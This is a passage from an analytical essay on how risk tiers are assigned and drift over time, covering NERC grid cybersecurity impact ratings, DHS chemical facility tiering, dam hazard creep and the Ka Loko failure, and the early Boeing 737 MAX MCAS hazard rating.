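The 1,500-megawatt test measures how much one system can control. It gives the same result for two identical systems with the same password as for two that have nothing in common, so it does not measure q. NERC's 2009 guideline was better in one respect, because it advised companies to evaluate units together whenever they shared a control system, wherever the units were. The 1,500-megawatt test counts only units at a single plant and leaves control across several sites to the separate criteria for control centers.

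### Everything gets a rating

Version 4 never took effect. NERC had always called it an interim step, and in January 2013 it submitted a version 5 that divided the grid's computer systems into three tiers. FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) approved the change and let companies go straight from version 3 to version 5. Systems at large control centers became high impact. The medium tier covered systems at other control centers and at roughly the plants and substations that would have been critical under version 4. Every other system that could affect the grid within 15 minutes was low impact.

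A company with any system that met the definition could no longer avoid every duty by submitting an empty list. The new definition covered misuse of a system as well as its loss, as Assante had urged in 2009. But FERC noted that the standards at first required no specific controls for low-impact systems and gave no objective way to judge the controls a company chose. It ordered NERC to fix this.

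Skipping version 4 also delayed the change. Companies would have had to meet its criteria by October 2014. The version 5 timetable described in FERC (2020) gave them until April 2016 for high- and medium-impact systems and April 2017 for low-impact ones. Meanwhile, the old standards stayed in force, and companies continued to use the methods that NERC had found inadequate. The first version 5 deadline came seven years after Assante's letter, and about eighteen months of that time was spent waiting for a better scheme instead of using the one FERC had already approved.

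### Many small targets

Most of the grid's computer systems are in the low tier. When FERC extended some supply-chain rules to them in March 2023, its acting chairman, Willie Phillips, said that the "vast majority" of assets were low impact and that the number would grow, Utility Dive reported. Each one matters little to the grid by itself, but an attacker could attack several.

A maintenance company might be able to reach forty solar farms of 75 megawatts each through one remote login. Each farm produces a twentieth of the 1,500-megawatt threshold, but together they produce 3,000 megawatts, twice the threshold. If each farm has a 1 percent chance of being down because of an attack in a given year, the average loss is 30 megawatts whether the attacks are independent or not. If they are independent, losing twenty farms at once is so unlikely that planners can ignore it. If every attack comes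 through the shared login, all forty farms go down together once in a hundred years on average. Someone rating the farms one by one would give them the same rating in both cases.

In a 2019 study of supply-chain risk, NERC similarly found that a coordinated attack on several low-impact sites with remote access could affect an entire interconnection, one of the few very large networks that make up the North American grid. In 2023, FERC approved a version of the rules, CIP-003-9, that dealt with one route for such an attack. It added two requirements on outside suppliers' remote access to low-impact systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023).

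FERC had also opened a wider inquiry into coordinated attacks. In response, NERC reviewed whether the criteria for the low tier were still right and published its findings in October 2022. It then had roughly three options. It could lower the thresholds, which would have pushed many small sites into an expensive tier; rate whatever the sites shared, such as the login, instead of the sites themselves; or leave the sites in the low tier and strengthen its safeguards. NERC mainly chose the third. *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes how the review led to a new standard, CIP-003-11, which NERC filed in December 2024. FERC then decided to withdraw its inquiry.

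The new standard requires companies to verify the identity of remote users, protect passwords and similar information sent over the network, and detect malicious traffic to or between low-impact sites that outsiders can reach. These controls suit the problem well because they apply to the connections through which one break-in could become forty. They should reduce q as well as the chance of the first break-in, and make it harder to use a low-impact system as a way into a more important one.

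### Where the rules stand in 2026

FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved the standard in March, almost seventeen years after Assante warned the industry about simultaneous attacks. The approval took effect in May, but a separate implementation plan sets companies' deadlines. Folkerth (2026) counted three approved versions of CIP-003 that month in *The Lighthouse*, a column from one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards.

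Two members of the public told FERC that the new standard was too weak. Tammer Haddad objected that companies would have to detect intruders but not respond to them, and cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has stayed hidden inside American infrastructure. Michael Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and a requirement to divide networks so that intruders could not move through them. FERC answered that companies already needed response plans for low-impact systems, and encouraged NERC to work on response times later. The objection still has some force, since detecting forty simultaneous intrusions is of little use if nobody has to respond quickly.

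FERC had also asked whether threats had changed enough since the 2022 review to justify another study. NERC and the industry's trade associations said another study would duplicate work already under way, including a plan to check the standards against new technologies such as cloud computing and artificial intelligence. Haddad pointed out that any assessment of threats goes out of date quickly. The thresholds are much less exposed to this problem, because companies apply them every year and a power plant's capacity rarely changes much within a year. But the number of plants an attacker can reach from one place can change quickly.

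Even good safeguards depend on companies taking the low tier seriously. NERC and its regional bodies review such weaknesses every few years, most recently in ERO Enterprise's *2024 CIP Themes and Lessons Learned* (2024). One theme was insufficient commitment to low impact programs, and the training company HSI titled its summary of the review *Insufficient Commitment to Low Impact Programs*. Owners seem to treat low risk as low priority, as do the regulators Black and Baldwin describe.

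Recent audits suggest that some companies still put shared control in the wrong tier. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes control centers that served several owners or sites but were rated low-impact. It also describes affiliates and suppliers with combined control over generation, and new generators that were running before their owners had registered them. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved a revised definition of "control center" to help companies identify such risks. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that NERC's oversight plan for 2027 still lists "aggregation of control" as a security concern. Companies still classify their own systems, and an auditor may not check the result until much later.

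## Chemical plants ranked from their own reports

From 2007 to 2023, owners of American chemical plants told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) which chemicals they held, and DHS worked out each plant's tier. Electricity companies, by contrast, chose their own tiers. Chemical plant owners could still affect the result through the figures they supplied, and a plant that sent no figures had no tier. DHS also made mistakes, and because it applied the same formulas to thousands of plants, one mistake could put hundreds of them in the wrong tier.

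### From an online form to a tier

Congress called for the scheme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) spending law for 2007 to stop terrorists from attacking plants or stealing their chemicals. DHS listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), the threshold is 10,000 pounds for butane, which is flammable, but only 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon. A plant at or above any threshold had to report its location, its chemicals and their quantities in an online form called the Top-Screen.

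DHS ran the answers through three models, each based on a different attack. In the first, terrorists release the chemical at the plant, and the model estimates the harm to people nearby. In the second, they steal it and use it wherever it would do the most damage. In the third, they sabotage a shipment by mixing it with water, which creates a toxic cloud in a medium-sized city. If the risk looked high enough, DHS gave the plant a provisional tier from 1 (the highest risk) to 4. The owner then sent in a longer assessment of the plant's weak points, and DHS set the final tier.

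Every plant in the four tiers had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and cybersecurity. Plants that DHS did not consider high-risk had no further duties. Owners of plants just above the bottom of tier 4 therefore probably had the most to gain from under-reporting.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) reports that by January 2013 DHS had reviewed about 40,000 plants and judged about 4,400 to be high-risk. DHS had set final tiers for 3,495 of them, with 117 in tier 1, 406 in tier 2, 1,040 in tier 3 and 1,932 in tier 4. It placed about nine in ten of these in a tier because of the risk of theft.

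### Mistakes in the formula

In February 2011 the officials who ran the release model told DHS managers that it contained incorrect data and had put some plants in the wrong tier. DHS corrected the model in June. The correction lowered the tier of about 250 plants, and about 100 of those later left the programme. This is one of the few recorded cases in which a scheme rated many sites as riskier than they were.

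DHS fixed the error in its model in four months, whereas the FAA took almost eleven years to decide that its air traffic systems were rated too low. DHS had the easier job because one change to the model re-rated all 250 plants together, nobody had to build anything to comply with a lower tier, and the owners had no reason to object.

A second defect came to light in October 2012. The model had left out population density for about 150 plants in places such as Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Officials first thought the omission might change the tiers of up to 11 plants, and later that it would affect about two, both already in a tier because of other chemicals. Although population density is an important input, leaving it out for these plants seems to have had little effect on the ratings.

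GAO's 2013 review found much larger omissions. Federal guidance treats risk as depending on the consequences of an attack, the threat (how likely someone is to try it) and the plant's vulnerability (how likely the attempt is to succeed). DHS counted deaths and injuries as consequences but left out economic damage. It ignored threat for the plants rated on theft and used five-year-old threat data for the rest. It also did not use vulnerability for any plant. As a result, the rating for about 90 percent of the plants with a final tier was based only on an estimate of casualties.

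Suppose two plants hold the same chemical in the same quantity. A thief would have a 10 percent chance of success at one and a 50 percent chance at the other, which has no guards. If thieves are equally likely to try both, the second plant is five times as risky, but DHS would have given both plants the same score.

DHS had asked owners about guards and fences in the longer assessment. Officials told GAO that they didn't use the answers because nobody had checked them and owners tended to overstate or understate their security. The worry was reasonable, but DHS accepted other unchecked figures from the same owners.

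Regulators also have a reason to leave vulnerability out. If a plant moved to a lower tier after it hired guards, it might no longer have to keep them. The FAA's argument about backups was circular in the same way. DHS officials said they did not expect to change a plant's tier for improving its security.

Their reason for ignoring threat was weaker. They said they could not predict where a thief would use a stolen chemical, so the analysis might not be worth its cost. GAO pointed out that the sabotage model included threat even though it also assumed an attack at an unknown place.

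### How far a toxic cloud would reach

Plants with toxic chemicals also had to report a "distance of concern", the radius within which a toxic cloud could kill or seriously injure people after a short exposure. Owners calculated it from the quantity of the chemical and the type of terrain, using an online tool from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). DHS used the distance to estimate how many people a release would kill.

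In its 2015 review, GAO took a random sample of 475 from the 36,811 plants that had filed a Top-Screen. It found 91 with toxic chemicals above the threshold and repeated the calculation for each, using the quantities and terrain that the plant itself had reported. One plant with more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia had reported a distance of 0.9 miles. The lowest figure that could have been correct was 2.4 miles. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the owner had understated the area in danger by a factor of

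(2.4 / 0.9)² ≈ 7.

If people were spread evenly around the plant, DHS would have missed six out of every seven who were at risk.

GAO's central estimates are that 4,173 of the 7,749 plants with toxic chemicals (54 percent) misreported the distance, and that 2,384 of those 4,173 (57 percent) reported too short a distance. GAO's summary gives lower percentages: 44 percent of plants misreported the distance, and about 43 percent of those reported too short a one. GAO got both of these percentages by dividing the low end of one estimate by the low end of another. The 43 percent figure suggests that most errors were on the cautious side, contrary to the central estimates.

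These proportions mean that the sample of 91 plants had 49 wrong distances, 28 of them too short. If honest mistakes were equally likely to be too short or too long, at least 28 of the 49 would be too short about one time in five. The sample is therefore weak evidence of cheating, much weaker than the German banks' default estimates.

Some owners may also have reported too short a distance by mistake. The EPA's rules deal with accidents and let owners account for dikes and enclosures that would slow a leak. DHS told them to leave these out because it was concerned with deliberate attacks. An owner who copied the EPA figure onto the Top-Screen would have understated the distance. DHS officials said they didn't check the distances because most owners would know the tool from their EPA reports, but that experience may have caused some of the errors.

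It is unclear how many plants were put in the wrong tier as a result. DHS recalculated the ratings in GAO's sample and found one plant that might be in the wrong category. That suggests about 85 plants nationwide, but the sample was so small that the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 543. GAO could not check DHS's result because it had no access to the rating software.

DHS argued that a wrong distance affected only the provisional tier, since the longer assessment came before the final tier. But about 80 percent of plants never reached that assessment, because DHS had ruled them out on the Top-Screen alone. DHS verified forms only from plants it had rated high-risk. It might therefore correct an owner who overstated the distance, but it would not correct one who understated it enough to stay out of the tiers. The FAA's appeals board had the same bias.

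DHS could have avoided the problem by calculating the figure itself, because it already held the quantities and terrain data that GAO used. Asking owners for the figure only added another chance of error.

### Plants that never filed

On April 17, 2013, a fire and explosion at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 260, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014) reports that about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate detonated.

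The company had told the EPA and the state of Texas in 2012 that it held 270 tons of ammonium nitrate and 110,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers* reports that it had not contacted DHS, which should have received the same information. A Reuters story in Carrier Management (2013) reports that DHS never received a Top-Screen from the company and so did not regulate it.

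Assigning the plant a tier might not have prevented the explosion. Chemical Facility Security News (2013), a specialist blog, pointed out soon afterwards that the explosion looked like an industrial accident and that CFATS inspectors had no power to correct unsafe conditions. The case does show that a plant could report a large stock of explosive material to two authorities and remain unknown to a third.

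In 2013, DHS compared its records with the EPA's and wrote to about 3,300 plants that seemed not to have filed. Staff had to match the two lists by hand, and 1,571 of the plants had already filed. Another 1,056 were required to file. By April 2015, DHS had rated 24 of these high-risk and had yet to decide on 44. The high-risk share was 2.3 percent, or 6.4 percent if all 44 proved to be high-risk, compared with about 8 percent of all plants that had filed by then. Most of the plants that had failed to file were probably no more dangerous than the others. But the comparison could find only plants that reported to the EPA. DHS also asked the states for their lists, and 14 of the 50 responded.

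A dishonest owner may be safer not filing than filing a false figure. An inspector can compare a false figure with the actual stock, but the department has nothing to check when a form is missing. In the under-rating inequality, C > p × F, the chance of detection p is therefore low. The fine F was also low in practice. The law allowed up to $25,000 a day for an owner who ignored an order, but GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reports that DHS had collected or imposed only $38,691.88 through five orders since the 2015 fiscal year, an average of about $7,700 each. Two of the five concerned a missing Top-Screen. Officials preferred to help owners comply, which may have been sensible, since heavy fines could discourage an owner who had missed the deadline from coming forward.

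### Rating every plant again

DHS spent 2013 to 2016 rebuilding its method. A panel of outside experts made 44 recommendations, and by May 2018 the department had addressed or was working on 39 of them. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, developed a model of economic damage and tested the finished method. DHS also changed how it scored threat and vulnerability.

From October 2016, DHS itself calculated how far a toxic cloud would reach. Staff also began to check almost every Top-Screen by hand before setting a tier. By February 2018 they had rejected 1,956 forms, mostly for errors such as a wrong flammability rating. They did not check first-time forms that listed no chemicals of interest, so an owner who left off every chemical could still have escaped notice. A desk check also can't reveal a false quantity that looks plausible. Inspectors verified forms on site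 only at high-risk plants.

The department then told every plant that had previously reported chemicals above a threshold to file again. By February 2018 it had applied the new method to 29,195 plants, including 26,828 it had already rated under the old one. It placed 3,500 of the plants in the four tiers.

| Result of the new rating | Plants |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the same tier | 1,001 |
| Moved to a different tier | 1,345 |
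| Left the tiers | 430 |
| Entered a tier after an earlier rating below tier 4 | 889 |
| Entered a tier as a new plant | 265 |

The first figure comes from subtracting the other plants in tiers from the 3,500, because GAO does not give it. Of the 2,776 plants that had been in a tier before, only 36 percent stayed in the same one.

The other 64 percent had not necessarily been misclassified. Some had changed their stocks since they last filed, which is drift. Others moved because DHS had improved its estimates of where people lived or of how much harm a stolen chemical could do. GAO lists these causes but does not say how many plants each one affected. The new method could also be wrong, although it had been through far more outside review than the first.

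The 889 plants that entered a tier for the first time are the most worrying, because they previously had no security duties under the programme. The normal re-rating schedule would not have found them. DHS generally planned for plants in tiers 1 and 2 to file a new Top-Screen every two years, and those in tiers 3 and 4 every three years. A plant outside the tiers would be re-rated only if its owner reported a change or DHS asked for a new form. Staff at the Tennessee Valley Authority postponed reviews of systems with low ratings, whereas the DHS schedule did not include plants outside the tiers.

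The 889 plants waited less time for safeguards than the first plants had. In the programme's early years, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assigned tiers much faster than it approved security plans. Its *Statement for the Record* (2013) shows that by July 2013, six years after the programme began, DHS had approved plans for 160 of 4,298 high-risk plants. Even in tier 1, only about half the plants had an approved plan. GAO estimated that year that clearing the backlog would take another seven to nine years.

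By 2015 the estimate had fallen to 9 to 12 months, which officials attributed to changes such as using smaller inspection teams and having inspectors help headquarters staff review the plans. But some plants with approved plans still lacked safeguards they had promised. Of the first 69 plants with completed inspection reports, 34 had missed the deadline for at least one promised measure.

### The end of the programme

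Congress had authorized CFATS only for limited periods. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), but the Senate went into recess without taking up the bill. Some members of Congress questioned the programme's effectiveness, its cost and its overlap with other federal rules. Senator Rand Paul objected to the burden it imposed (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The programme's legal authority expired on July 28.

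The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme by then, could no longer require reports, inspect plants or enforce their security plans. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* encourages owners to keep their safeguards anyway.

Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security* describes how plants moved in and out of the tiers before the lapse as their chemical stocks rose and fell. Four months after the lapse, CISA estimated that at least 200 more plants had acquired chemicals that needed better protection. It presumably projected that number from earlier years, since owners no longer had to report.

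Congress had not revived the programme by September 2026, when GAO's *Chemical Security* described what was left. Owners now decide how much security their plants need. CISA offers voluntary help, but its chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and it has stopped most on-site assessments.

Owners have also lost the ability to check workers against the government's terrorist watchlist. CFATS had screened about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. GAO recommended that CISA develop a voluntary replacement, but DHS rejected the idea in August 2026.

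CISA has not assessed how the loss of CFATS affected security. GAO considered analysing the old inspection and enforcement records but found them too unreliable because CISA no longer maintained them properly. GAO did use a list of the roughly 3,200 plants that were in the tiers when the programme ended, but CISA has no means of collecting the information needed to update it.

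## Dams that became dangerous because people moved in below them

A dam can go from the lowest tier to the highest because someone has built houses downstream, even if the dam and the rules haven't changed. Engineers call this hazard creep. The same kind of drift occurs when a school opens across the road from a fireworks depot. A chemical plant, by contrast, could change tier when its stocks changed or when the government corrected a formula.

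### What the three classes measure

American regulators generally sort dams into three classes by what would happen if they failed. The failure of a high-hazard dam would probably kill at least one person. The failure of a significant-hazard dam would probably kill nobody but could cause serious economic or environmental damage or cut off essential services. The failure of a low-hazard dam would do little damage, mostly to the owner's property.

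The class has nothing to do with the dam's condition. A sound new dam above a town is high-hazard, and a crumbling one above an empty valley is low-hazard. The Congressional Research Service's *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (2023) describes risk as having three parts, which can be written as

risk = P(flood or earthquake) × P(dam fails when it comes) × harm.

A dam's class reflects only the harm a failure would cause, and only coarsely. A single house in the flood zone can put a dam in the high class, and adding a hundred more leaves the class unchanged even though far more people are in danger.

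### How much of the increase is creep

The Army Corps of Engineers keeps the National Inventory of Dams, which relies on reports from states and federal agencies. *In an era of extreme weather, concerns grow over dam safety* (Leslie, 2019) gives the number of high-hazard dams in the inventory for 1999 and 2017. Two report cards from the American Society of Civil Engineers, *Dams* (ASCE, 2017) and *Dams* (ASCE, 2025), also give counts, as does a review by the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO, 2020).

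| Date | High-hazard dams | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 9,314 | Leslie |
| 2000 | 9,921 | Congressional Research Service |
| 2016 | nearly 15,500 | ASCE |
| 2017 | 12,557 | Leslie |
| 2019 | 15,621 | ASDSO |
| January 2023 | 14,934 | Congressional Research Service |
| August 2024 | over 16,700 | ASCE |

The count of high-hazard dams fell by nearly 3,000 between 2016 and 2017 probably because Leslie's figures cover only the dams that states regulate, since ASDSO counted 12,887 of those in 2019. The dip in 2023 looks like a gap in reporting, because the inventory had no hazard class for 11,545 dams that January, and the Congressional Research Service used 2019 data for Texas in its map of high-hazard dams.

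If Leslie's two figures are comparable, the number of state-regulated high-hazard dams rose by 35 percent in 18 years. ASCE's *Dams* (2021) reports that the national number more than doubled over two decades, but none of these counts supports that.

New dams probably explain little of the increase, because the inventory lists only about 4,700 dams of any class built since 2000. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) considers development downstream of existing dams the main cause, and the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) attributes most of a 20 percent rise since 2012 to it.

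Causes other than people moving in can put many more dams in the high-hazard class, as happened in Hawaii. *History of Some Significant Dams in Hawaii* (2008) put just over half of the state's 130 or so regulated dams in that class. By the end of the 2024 fiscal year, the state's Department of Land and Natural Resources had 118 of 127 in it, or 93 percent. In between, the department had modelled dam breaks across the state and updated the classes accordingly. The definition had also become broader. The old rule required probable loss of "lives and extensive property damage", while the current one requires only probable loss of life. People were probably living below many of these dams all along, in which case the dams had been misclassified from the start.

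### What a higher class costs

A spillway lets floodwater past a dam before it can pour over the top and wash the dam away. *The hazard classification of a dam can change over time (hazard creep)*, a paper on lessons from dam failures, explains that engineers commonly design a low-hazard dam's spillway for a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year. A high-hazard dam generally has to withstand the probable maximum flood, the largest that could conceivably occur there. The chance of at least one flood bigger than the 1-in-100 flood in n years is

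1 − 0.99ⁿ.

American dams are 64 years old on average. Over 64 years, a flood with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any given year has a 47 percent chance of occurring at least once, assuming the climate stays the same. An owner might reasonably accept those odds for a dam above a pasture, but not for one above a street of houses.

The owner of a high-hazard dam also needs an emergency action plan, which sets out whom to warn and which areas would flood. Inspections usually become more frequent. A re-rated dam may not meet the requirements of its new class, as FEMA's *Risk Exposure and Residual Risk Related to Dams* (2018) notes. The owner then has to bring it up to a standard that didn't apply when it was built. About half of the money spent repairing American dams goes into enlarging or altering spillways, according to a former Army Corps official Leslie interviewed.

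ASDSO estimates that rehabilitating the country's 15,412 non-federal high-hazard dams would cost $37.4 billion, an average of $2.4 million per dam, compared with $1.7 million for other non-federal dams. These averages include dams that need no work, so the cost for a dam that does is typically higher. The estimate also combines ordinary ageing with upgrades, so it is hard to tell how much of the cost is due to people moving in below the dams.

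The owner generally pays for the work. About 65 percent of dams are privately owned, and many owners can't afford it, according to ASDSO (2025). Only about half the states offer them grants or loans, and those are limited. The federal grant programme for high-hazard dams can receive up to $60 million a year. At that rate, covering $37.4 billion would take more than 600 years. ASCE reports that the programme received nothing in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. A 2021 infrastructure law had provided $800 million for this programme and another, but the government redirected nearly half of it.

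The developers who sell the houses and the local authorities that approve them cause the hazard creep, but they often pay nothing towards the dam's upgrade. The local authority often doesn't own the dam, as Informed Infrastructure's *Dam Infrastructure Faces Off With Climate Change and Limited Funding* notes, and the owner has little say in whether the houses are approved.

This gives the owner a reason not to report new houses. In the under-rating inequality, C > p × F, the saving C may be millions of dollars, and the owner can get it without falsifying anything. About half the states also make owners hire the engineers who inspect their dams, much as polluting plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors.

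### Ka Loko

Ka Loko Dam, on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, was still in the low-hazard class when it failed on March 14, 2006. Almost 400 million gallons of water flooded the valley below and killed seven people. Robert Godbey, a lawyer the state appointed to investigate, found in *Report of the Independent Civil Investigation* (2007) that nobody had ever changed the dam's rating or carried out a dam safety inspection there.

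A sugar company built Ka Loko Dam in Hawaii in 1890. The Army Corps of Engineers rated it low-hazard under a 1972 law on dam inspections, so the Corps left it out when inspecting the state's high-hazard dams between 1978 and 1981. The state took over in 1987, and its contractors also inspected only high-hazard dams between 1993 and 1998.

Hawaii's rules required an inspection of every dam at least once every five years, whatever its class. But the state had the equivalent of one and a half dam safety employees, though ASDSO recommended six and a half. Officials wrote to the owner, James Pflueger, in 1999, 2000 and 2001 to arrange an inspection, but none took place.

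By then, earth-moving equipment had filled in the dam's emergency spillway, apparently while creating building sites around the reservoir in about late 1997. A local resident warned Pflueger by fax in June 1998 that 8 to 10 feet of fill seemed to cover it. Inspectors from other agencies came to the area several times on other business, most recently a week before the failure, but none noticed that the spillway was missing. Godbey thought a trained dam inspector would surely have seen it. The missing spillway wouldn't have changed the dam's class, which depends only on the harm a failure would do.

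Pflueger later pleaded no contest to felony reckless endangerment, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *More Than 40% Of Hawaii Dams In Poor Or Unsatisfactory Condition* (2019). His property company pleaded no contest to manslaughter over the seven deaths.

It is unclear whether the low rating was wrong from the start or became wrong as people moved in. Godbey called the rating a mistake but found no sign that officials had failed to follow procedure. The paper on hazard creep uses Ka Loko as an example of what can happen when creep goes unrecognized.

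A high rating would probably have led to an inspection and an emergency plan, but it is less certain that it would have saved the dam. Godbey's engineering expert thought water had probably flowed over the top because there was no spillway. Engineers who later tested the ground concluded the dam had slid on a layer of weak clay, which a visual inspection could easily have missed. An emergency plan might still have helped people leave during the weeks of heavy rain before the failure.

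The next fatal dam failure in the United States, by Leslie's account, was at Spencer Dam in Nebraska in March 2019, when the water swept away a house with a man inside. Spencer was not rated high-hazard either, so it had no formal emergency plan. The high-hazard class is meant to include every dam whose failure would probably kill someone, yet neither dam was in it. Two failures are too few to show how often ratings are wrong.

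### Inspecting low-hazard dams last

Godbey thought it reasonable for a short-staffed agency to inspect high-hazard dams first, and many states write that priority into their rules. These are some of the inspection intervals he found in 2007, with Hawaii's rule at the time for comparison.

| State | High hazard | Significant hazard | Low hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 3 years | 5 years | no set interval |
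| New York | 2 years | 4 years | as needed |
| Pennsylvania (owner inspects) | 3 months | 1 year | 1 year |
| Hawaii | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |

Leslie reports that in 2019 states required inspections of high-hazard dams every two and a half years on average, but the actual intervals were much longer. Eleven states did not inspect low-hazard dams at all.

This order makes sense for finding cracks and blocked spillways, because a failure at a high-hazard dam would do the most harm. It works badly for finding creep, because new houses can raise the rating only of dams below the top class, and inspectors visit those least. If houses are equally likely to appear at any time between visits, the average wait for an inspection is half the interval. Under New York's rule, that is two years for a significant-hazard dam, and there is no limit for a low-hazard one.

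Hawaii set the same inspection interval for every hazard class, but this did not help Ka Loko, because officials who couldn't inspect every dam on time gave priority to high-hazard ones. Auditors found that the Tennessee Valley Authority also gave low-rated computer systems lower priority. In January 2023, the national dam inventory similarly had no condition rating for 77 percent of non-federal low-hazard dams, compared with 24 percent of high-hazard ones.

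More visits would require many more inspectors. Each state inspector is responsible for about 190 dams on average, and in 2019 Oklahoma had three full-time inspectors for 4,621 dams. If each visited one dam every working day, they would take about six years to get to every dam.

An agency could find new houses below a dam without sending an engineer there, by comparing aerial photographs or building permits with a map of the area that would flood. Godbey found that Georgia updated its inventory of all dams every five years, which gave it a chance to revise their classes. But owners of low-hazard dams generally don't have to produce flood maps, so the dams most likely to need a higher rating often lack one.

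### Limiting creep and paying for it

Hawaii's DLNR made up for the missing maps by modelling dam breaks itself between 2007 and 2011, and by 2019 Ka Loko was listed as high-hazard. Even after the re-rating, 98 of the state's 127 regulated dams were in poor or unsatisfactory condition in 2024. Because 93 percent of the regulated dams are rated high-hazard, the rating no longer helps officials much in deciding where to go first.

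The Army Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, two large federal dam owners, now estimate each dam's risk instead of relying only on the probable maximum flood. Their method accounts for how likely a dam is to fail and how many people live below it, so it can distinguish a dam above one farmhouse from a dam above a city. But it requires money and expertise that many smaller agencies lack.

Other remedies aim to keep new buildings out of the flood zone below a dam. The paper on hazard creep suggests that local governments restrict building there, or at least consult dam regulators before approving it. Dam owners could also buy the land or the right to keep it empty. Both approaches work only if someone has mapped the flood zone before building starts. Building limits also shift the cost to landowners downstream. California requires sellers to tell buyers that a property lies in such a zone,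 which may deter some buyers but doesn't prevent building.

Developers could also share the cost of upgrading the dam, which would make them consider an expense they now leave to the owner. A simple version would charge whoever caused the re-rating, but then the builder of the first house might owe millions of dollars while the builder of the next hundred owed nothing. A fee on every new house in the flood zone would be fairer and would give developers no reason to wait for someone else to build first.

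For a new dam, the owner can build to the high-hazard standard from the start. Ignoring interest, this is worth the money if

E < p × R,

where E is the extra cost now, p is the chance that houses will eventually force an upgrade, and R is the cost of the upgrade. If the larger spillway adds $300,000 and a later upgrade would cost $2.4 million, building it now pays when p is above 12.5 percent. If the upgrade would come only after thirty years and money earns 3 percent a year, the figure rises to about 30 percent. The calculation leaves out the danger to people living below the dam before the upgrade is finished, which favours building the larger spillway at once.

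Most American dams are too old for that choice. FEMA suggests interim measures, such as keeping the reservoir lower, while an owner looks for money to upgrade a dam. A lower reservoir has more room for floodwater, which reduces the risk almost immediately, but it also holds less water for the farms, towns or power stations that depend on it.

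## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard rating that did not follow the design

Dam owners usually don't cause hazard creep, but Boeing's own engineers caused the drift in the 737 MAX. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing gave one of its automatic functions much more control over the tail but did not change the function's hazard rating or update the main safety analysis. False activations of that function led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

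### Four hazard classes

Aircraft makers rate each way a function can fail by its worst effect on the aircraft. One function can have several ratings, because it may be harmless to lose but harmful if it switches on at the wrong moment. Each rating has a limit on how often the failure may happen.

| Class | Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
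| Major | reduced control or backup, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | a large loss of safety margin, perhaps with a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion |

Higher classes also require more analysis. Engineers don't have to calculate a probability for a minor failure, but for hazardous and catastrophic failures they have to look for combinations of faults as well as single faults. No single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophe, so a function that could crash the aircraft if it received a false reading can't depend on one sensor.

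An airline fleet of 350 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day logs about 1.3 million hours a year. If failures occurred at the highest rate allowed for their rating, this fleet would have a major failure about 13 times a year and a catastrophic one about once in 780 years. Rating a failure as major therefore means assuming that ordinary crews will face it fairly often and cope with it.

### From fast turns to slow flight

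The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they tended to push the nose up in some high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It responded to a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

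At first MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft handled unacceptably at low speed near a stall, when the wings lose lift because the nose is too high. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign in March 2016. MCAS could now also act at low speed and move the stabilizer by about 2.5 degrees, roughly four times as far.

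There was a physical reason for the larger movement. As a rough rule,

push on the tail ∝ stabilizer angle × speed².

At a given stabilizer angle, doubling the aircraft's speed makes the push four times as strong. The stabilizer stays where MCAS left it while the nose drops and the aircraft speeds up, so the push grows. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, and the new version could seem no more dangerous than the old one because four times the angle at half the speed gives the same push.

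MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots finished correcting it. Boeing concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct each one before the next.

### What Boeing checked again

Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor. It rated a false activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in a rarer set of flight conditions. For the hazardous case, it counted only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions. The system itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours, because

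1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

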